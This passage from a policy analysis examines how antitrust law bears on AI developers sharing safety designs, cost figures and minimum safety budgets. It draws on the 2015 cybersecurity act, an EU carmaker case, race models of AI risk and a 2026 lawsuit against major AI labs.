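Congress turned much of the agencies' position into law with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping one another deal with a cybersecurity threat. This applies only if they act for a cybersecurity purpose and the exchange helps protect an information system or the information on it.

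Congress limited the exemption in section 108(e) of the act. As the U.S. Code records, nothing in the act permits price-fixing, boycotts, or "exchanges of price or cost information", customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Despite its heading, "Prohibited conduct", the clause doesn't make every exchange of costs illegal. It leaves such exchanges outside the exemption, so a court would judge them under ordinary antitrust law. If Alder sent Birch a defensive measure along with its price, the exemption would presumably cover the measure but not the price.

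Few AI safeguards would qualify under the act anyway, because it covers tools that protect information systems, such as one that keeps hackers out of Alder's servers. It has no provision for safeguards that protect people, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reaches the same conclusion about AI risks generally, and supports a July 2026 bill that would protect information-sharing on a list of those risks.

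The act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It originally ran until 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but a July vote to open debate on the bill failed in the Senate.

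If the act expires, companies will keep its protection for exchanges they made while it was in force. For later exchanges, they would have to rely on the 2014 statement, which does not bind private plaintiffs.

### What European officials accepted in the car case

On the day the European Commission fined the German carmakers for coordinating AdBlue tanks and exchanging consumption figures, its competition department also listed eight kinds of cooperation on exhaust cleaning that it saw no reason to investigate further. The table gives six of them, and the AI equivalents are only analogies.

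| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker added its own data for each car, and the platform did not appear to make cleaning less effective | Shared filter code, with each developer choosing its own threshold |
| Focused joint development on liquid AdBlue systems | Each carmaker could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint work on one type of classifier |
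| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money | A common format for reporting jailbreaks |
| Wrote specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each carmaker could demand more | A minimum test for every filter |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one fluid to suit every car | A common standard for labelling training examples |
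| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Drivers seemed unlikely to choose a car for its warnings | A common message when a filter blocks a request |

The dosing software is the closest thing on the list to a safeguard design. It controlled how much AdBlue a car injected, but each carmaker supplied its own data, so two cars with the same software could clean their exhaust to different standards. The department accepted the shared software, but the exchanged consumption figures, which gave some indication of the standard each carmaker had chosen, were part of the infringement.

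A classifier is also separate from its setting. Alder could give Birch its code and test results, and Birch would still have to choose how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. If Alder also disclosed the threshold it planned to use next year, Birch would know how much protection to expect from Alder's product, which would make the disclosure more like sharing the consumption figures than sharing the software.

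AI safeguard standards need more care than the standard filler neck did. The department saw no sign that a standard neck made exhaust cleaning less effective, but a standard strength for filters would directly affect how well they worked. Developers could reduce the danger by following the example of the carmakers' specifications for parts, which set a minimum and let each company go further. The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were divided on such standards. One thought that a standard-setting organisation might address AI safety under existing law, while another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

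The department's list is weaker authority than a court ruling. The head of the department wrote that the letter reflected the department's views and was not a Commission decision, and finding no reason to investigate is not approval. The list also contains no exchange of cost figures, and cost savings appear only as a benefit of the standard neck.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

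American developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. According to ICLE, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to use the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a company's model without permission by training another model on its answers.

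Just Security cites a think tank's list of information that would help developers catch the copiers. The list includes signs that identify suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts connect from, patterns in their behaviour, and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that other companies can match without reading the text). This information resembles the threat signatures in the 2014 statement, and none of it concerns costs.

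The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. So they seem to have held back from sharing designs for this defence, which is more cautious than the 2014 statement appears to require. But some ways of countering distillation are legally risky. If all the members agreed to refuse service to the same customers, a court might regard that as a boycott.

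Neither ICLE nor Just Security mentions members sharing figures on spending, staffing or capability costs. Members may still discuss these in private, but companies too nervous to discuss a technical defence are unlikely to have agreed to exchange budgets.

### Five questions before sharing a figure

A developer that wants to share a design often has to decide what to do with the numbers attached to it. No court has adopted a test for this, but the policies and cases suggest five questions:

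1. Does the recipient need the figure to build, run or check the safeguard?
2. Does the figure describe a method that others can reproduce, or a particular company's product, customers or staff?
3. Is the figure old enough that the company's decisions have since moved on?
4. Does the figure reveal what the company will do next?
5. Who will receive it?

The first question is whether anyone needs the figure, because sharing one that nobody needs creates a legal risk without any benefit. In their 2000 guidelines, the American agencies accepted that competitors often have to share information to make a useful collaboration work. They would have little reason to accept the sharing of a budget that made no difference to the work.

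It matters who receives cost information, both outside the companies and within them. According to ICLE, a proposed settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, would let the software use a landlord's own private data and anything available to the public, but not other landlords' private data. An AI developer that publishes a figure gives customers the same information it gives its rivals. If it must share the figure privately, it can at least ask the recipient to keep it among engineers and away from the people who set prices. The July 2026 bill would require similar internal controls to keep companies from using what they learn for other purposes.

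### Hard cases

A paper that states a classifier's overhead, as Anthropic's did in 2025 with an estimate of 23.7%, raises few problems under these questions. Engineers need such a figure before they adopt the method, the researchers explained the set-up, and anyone could read the result. The risk would rise if the paper also announced that the company would halve the overhead on its main product by spring and cut the product's price, because rivals could treat a public plan as an invitation to follow.

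A private note about the same classifier in a named product is much riskier. Suppose an engineer at Alder writes to a friend at Birch that the filter on Alder's coding assistant costs 50 cents per million tokens. Birch doesn't need this figure, because a count of operations would be more useful to it. The figure is also current, and Alder's customers will never see it. The 2015 act would not protect the note, and TruSTAR's members had to promise not to send anything like it. One such message may do little harm to competition, but if engineers at the two companies regularly exchanged this information, a plaintiff could compare the companies with the box makers in *Container*.

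If Alder and Birch build a classifier together, they have to share some cost information. If they split a $12 million development cost equally, each must know the total but learns nothing about the other's business. Running costs reveal more. Suppose a joint company runs the classifier for both for $20 million a year and charges them in proportion to their requests. If Birch pays $5 million, it knows that Alder pays $15 million and handles three times as many requests. If Birch handles 30 billion requests, it can work out that Alder handles 90 billion, and output is among the figures the American agencies consider sensitive.

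The partners can avoid this by sharing only the development work and running separate copies. A joint service could charge a fixed price per request and keep its total revenue secret, since either partner could subtract its own bill from the total to find the other's.

A joint project might also get some legal protection that an informal exchange wouldn't. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law from 1984, companies can notify the government of a joint research venture. According to Just Security, AI developers can seldom use this process because it suits formal contracts, while safety researchers often need to compare notes quickly. A jointly built classifier would probably need a formal contract anyway. ICLE notes that Europe has a safe harbour for joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. Two leading frontier developers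 could easily exceed that, and would then have to justify their project individually.

Joint evaluations can expose refusal rates even when nobody intends to share them. According to ICLE, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. Customers could have sent those models the same questions and counted the refusals, so the companies probably learned little that the public couldn't. ICLE cites a Lawfare analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may be discouraging joint tests of unreleased models.

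Such tests would reveal more. Suppose Alder's next model refuses 9% of a set of harmless chemistry questions and Birch's refuses 4%. Birch would know before launch that chemists were likely to prefer its model, and Alder might loosen its filter in response. The same test might show that Alder's model answered 1% of dangerous requests and Birch's answered 6%. Alder could then decide it was being more careful than necessary.

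To fix its own filter, each developer needs its own results and the questions its model got wrong, but not the other developer's rates. An independent evaluator could give each developer its own results before launch and publish both sets afterwards, so that customers could compare the models. This would delay the comparison by only a few weeks or months and would prevent either developer from adjusting its safeguards to the other's unreleased product.

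In the last example, Alder sends Birch a filter design with a spreadsheet that lists 20,000 chip-hours to train the filter, 40,000 labelled examples, six engineers for four months and a $50 million filtering budget for next year. Birch needs the figures for chip-hours and examples, because anyone who builds the filter will need roughly the same amounts. The staffing figure is also useful, and it describes work that is already finished. The $50 million depends on Alder's traffic and plans, so Alder should delete it.

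Birch doesn't need the $50 million figure to build a filter. Its safety team might still call it the most useful line in the spreadsheet, because the finance director won't approve a filter without evidence that a rival pays for one. That is a reason to compare budgets, but an anonymous survey with old data would serve the purpose with less risk, and Birch could build the filter while it waited for the results.

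## Agreements to spend more on safety, and the dispute over an exemption

Besides comparing their safety budgets, Alder and Birch could agree on a minimum that each would spend. They would then exchange figures to check that neither had spent less. Such an agreement appeals to people who think competition makes developers spend too little on safety.

### Why a developer might want a minimum

An OpenAI safety researcher who resigned some months after Jan Leike did made the basic argument that even a company that wants to be responsible has rivals that can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes the remark as an example of a race to the bottom on safety.

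In the earlier example, safety won enough customers to pay for itself. Suppose instead that high safety costs a developer $40 million a quarter and wins it only $10 million of business from a laxer rival. Suppose also that a developer with low safety lowers its own and its rival's expected profits by $25 million a quarter each, because an accident at either company would frighten away customers of both. The table gives quarterly profits in millions of dollars.

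| | Birch chooses low safety | Birch chooses high safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder chooses low safety** | Each earns 50 | Alder earns 65, Birch earns 45 |
| **Alder chooses high safety** | Alder earns 45, Birch earns 65 | Each earns 60 |

With these numbers, the developers face the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears. Each earns $5 million more with low safety whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn $50 million instead of $60 million. A binding promise by both to choose high safety would earn each of them $10 million more a quarter, not counting any benefit to the public.

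Alder and Birch would need cost figures to enforce this agreement. Alder would keep its promise with a δ of at least 0.33 if Birch could respond to a breach after one quarter, and at least 0.76 if Birch took four quarters. These thresholds come from the same condition used earlier for agreements to hold safety spending down. Regular cost data can therefore help enforce a minimum on safety spending as well as a ceiling.

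There is some evidence that developers think this way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all of them to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow, though the developers may simply have thought a pause unnecessary. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A promise about budgets would have the same structure. But Anthropic and OpenAI each interrupted some of their own training in 2026 without waiting for anyone, so competition doesn't rule out caution altogether.

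### What a minimum budget would buy

A developer could cheat on an agreed minimum by overstating its safety spending, which is easy because that spending is loosely defined. Suppose the minimum were $250 million a year. Birch, which reported $200 million in the earlier comparison, could comply by adding the $60 million it spends on security staff to its safety total, without making its customers any safer.

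A spending rule also penalises good engineering. When Alder replaced its filters with cheaper ones, its reported safety spending fell from $300 million to $254 million. Under a minimum of $275 million, it would have to spend another $21 million, which might fund useful research or might achieve little.

Developers could instead set the minimum as a share of computing power, which would leave less for other work. A company with 1,000 units of computing power that raised its safety share from 8% to 20% would have 800 units left for training models and serving customers instead of 920, a cut of 13%. Until it bought more chips, the agreement would partly be an agreement to produce less, and courts treat those much more harshly than agreements to do research together.

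A spending minimum set as a fixed amount would also take a larger share of smaller rivals' revenue. A $200 million minimum is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40% for one that takes in $500 million. Large developers could support such a rule sincerely and still benefit if it kept competitors out.

### What race models say about information

Economic models of a technology race give a reason to be careful about what developers reveal when they check on one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

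A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on how far the leader is ahead. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

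*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead, Δ, is Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Closer races are therefore more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

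| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it requires teams not to know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant. They show that learning the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. In the third row, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

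Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explains more of this pattern. Their 2024 paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and compete harder. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces the danger. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, since the highest score always wins.

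It is hard to say whether commercial AI is a decisive race. It seems not to be, because several developers sell similar models at once and a small lead rarely drives the others out. That could change if one company's models became good enough to design their own successors.

In both models, however, only information about capability varies. A team that knows its rival's capability still has to guess how careful the rival is, so neither result shows that sharing safety budgets would be dangerous. Knowledge of safety effort might even help, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than competition would make them, and such an agreement needs a way to check on its members. Armstrong and colleagues add that keeping capabilities secret can damage the trust that agreements depend on.

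A safety figure can also disclose a company's capability. If Alder tells Birch that it devotes 90 units of computing power to safety and that this is 10% of the total, Birch learns that Alder has 900 units in all. Birch can infer a lot from that total about what models Alder can train. An agreement that sets the minimum as a percentage therefore forces its members either to reveal their total computing power or to let an outsider calculate the percentage. A minimum in dollars discloses less but is a heavier burden on small companies.

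### Why good motives may not be enough

Courts may not accept safety as a reason for rivals to limit competition. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding in the society's code of ethics. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. For example, an engineer who had won a contract with a very low bid might spend too little time checking a bridge.

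The engineers may have been right about the danger to bridges, but the Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", in a passage that Felstead quotes. On his reading, Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, and courts are unlikely to listen to an argument that it is too dangerous for a particular industry.

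If Alder and Birch told a judge that competition made them spend too little on safety, they would be making much the same argument. Unlike a ban on bidding, their agreement would leave them free to compete on price and to spend more than the minimum, so a judge might consider it more patiently. But it would still stop either company from offering a cheaper product with less safety work behind it, and some customers might want that product.

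The developers would face more serious legal trouble if they also tried to protect the money that pays for their safety work. Felstead gives the example of companies that promise not to undercut one another on price so that each can fund its safety research. A court could treat this as price-fixing and condemn it without considering the reason for it.

Developers could reply that preventing harm enlarges the market. Suppose 100 hospitals refuse to buy AI because they can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one, and a common minimum persuades 20 of them to buy. The agreement would then have increased sales, which benefits competition as well as safety, and *Professional Engineers* would be a weaker objection. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college sports, the Court recognised that some products need cooperation between rivals to exist, since teams can't play without agreeing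 on the rules.

But the reply needs evidence that customers would buy more, and a private budget agreement is unlikely to supply it, because figures that only Alder and Birch see can't reassure hospitals. A published test of how well each product resists attacks would tell hospitals more and restrict the two companies less. AI models are also already sold without such an agreement, so they don't depend on one the way a football match depends on rules.

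A second reply is that the minimum is, in legal terms, ancillary, meaning that it serves a larger, lawful cooperation. The American agencies' 2000 guidelines, since withdrawn, accepted such restrictions if they were reasonably related to a joint project and reasonably necessary for its benefits. Suppose Alder and Birch set up a joint testing laboratory and each promises to pay at least $20 million a year towards it. Without the promise, each might leave the other to pay. Checking those payments is part of running the laboratory. A promise about each company's entire safety budget would be much harder to defend this way, because the laboratory could work well without it.

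Felstead mentions a third reply, that frontier AI is fundamentally different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. The risk to outsiders doesn't distinguish AI from engineering, since most people who cross a bridge didn't hire its engineer, though the scale of the possible harm might. But Felstead thinks a company's lawyers would worry first about years of litigation, in which a losing defendant pays three times the damage it caused.

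### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument over an exemption began with a proposal to slow down development. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, as summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to development, possibly including caps on the computing power used for training. Other governments would join last.

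Amodei acknowledged that the second step might be illegal without official help. He asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote instead that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

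The replies from Washington were mostly sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, quoted by Mondaq, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He suspected that established companies wanted both rules that newcomers couldn't afford and permission to cooperate with one another. A fixed minimum safety budget would be open to the same suspicion. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under the previous administration, also opposed special treatment. She thought existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and said it contained no exemption for AI.

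Two antitrust officials thought the companies could do much on safety without an exemption. Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern and suggested that existing law had room for cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate joint work on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Miller, writing from private practice in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

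The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November gave a wider range of reasons. One wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown they couldn't be relied on to remove the risks themselves. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, because without it companies might gradually cooperate more and more without anyone's approval.

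The companies and their critics were partly talking about different legal tools. An exemption is a law that removes liability. Guidance only tells companies how an agency expects to use its powers, and according to Mondaq, an agency can't create an exemption by issuing guidance. A "waiver" from the Justice Department would therefore probably not have stopped the lawsuit that came six days after Amodei's essay.

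### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for Northern California. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) identifies the case as *Buist et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to these services since 12 September. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow development, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that subscribers will get slower improvements for their money.

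Their evidence of an agreement includes the public support that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave Amodei's essay. It also includes contacts that they say began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. CBS News quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*.

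The plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training and release dates. The order would still let each company take safety measures independently. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, but several chief executives could publicly support an essay without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show a loss, because the period they complain about had lasted six days when they sued.

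No court appears to have ruled on any of this. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November but covering events up to the end of September, described the case only as a new lawsuit.

The complaint, as press reports describe it, contains nothing about safety budgets or cost figures. Subscribers might welcome an agreement to spend more on safety if it made the products more reliable. But if the agreement reserved a fifth of each company's computing power for safety, they could challenge it as a joint limit on the amount left for training.

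### Felstead's proposals and budget data

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has made the most detailed proposals for changing the law. One statute he discusses, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the act does not protect exchanges of information on costs, prices or profits unless the joint project reasonably requires them. The joint laboratory's members could probably compare their contributions under this rule, but not their whole safety budgets.

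Felstead would instead amend the act to cover agreements to pause development when testing reveals a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. He doesn't propose changing the rule on costs.

He also supports a draft law from the Law Reform Institute, modelled on the cybersecurity act of 2015. It would exempt companies that exchange information "relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. Alder might argue that its safety budget qualifies, since a rival needs the figure to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. The passage that Felstead quotes neither includes nor excludes costs, whereas the 2015 act expressly excludes them. Under the draft, the agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

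Congress may do nothing, so Felstead suggests that the agencies issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research. The old safety zones would be little use to frontier developers, because one covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another required at least three independent research efforts that could substitute for the joint one. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, but the department can decline to state its intentions. Felstead thinks this risk may be putting companies off asking, since a refusal would leave them more exposed than before.

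His analysis of pauses applies to budgets more easily than his legislative proposals do. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work when a model fails a safety test, and finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to stopping. The last column of the table extends his reasoning to a minimum budget.

| Form of the pause | Felstead's view of the legal risk | The same form for a safety budget |
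|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement | Each publishes its own minimum |
| Developers sign a contract | Considerable, since a court may see a limit on output | They promise one another a minimum and exchange figures |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger a pause for all | In between, because one firm's failure still restricts the others | The auditor checks the accounts and reports only whether each met the minimum |
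| A law requires it | None, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | A law sets the minimum and a regulator checks it |

Felstead points out that in the second form, the terms that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for breaking it, are also the best evidence that rivals made an agreement. This applies even more to budgets, because the developers would be sending one another current cost figures every quarter. If their minimum later became a normal amount that nobody exceeded, they would already have the means to stop one another from spending more.

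The evaluators in Amodei's first step might be able to check budgets without such an exchange. Holland & Knight notes that developers can admit them without coordinating with competitors, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. An evaluator inside Alder could confirm that the company had spent its announced minimum, and Birch would learn only that Alder had done so. Alder could still lower its minimum the following year. If Alder announced an increase conditional on Birch doing the same, a plaintiff might call the announcement an offer and Birch's next budget an acceptance.
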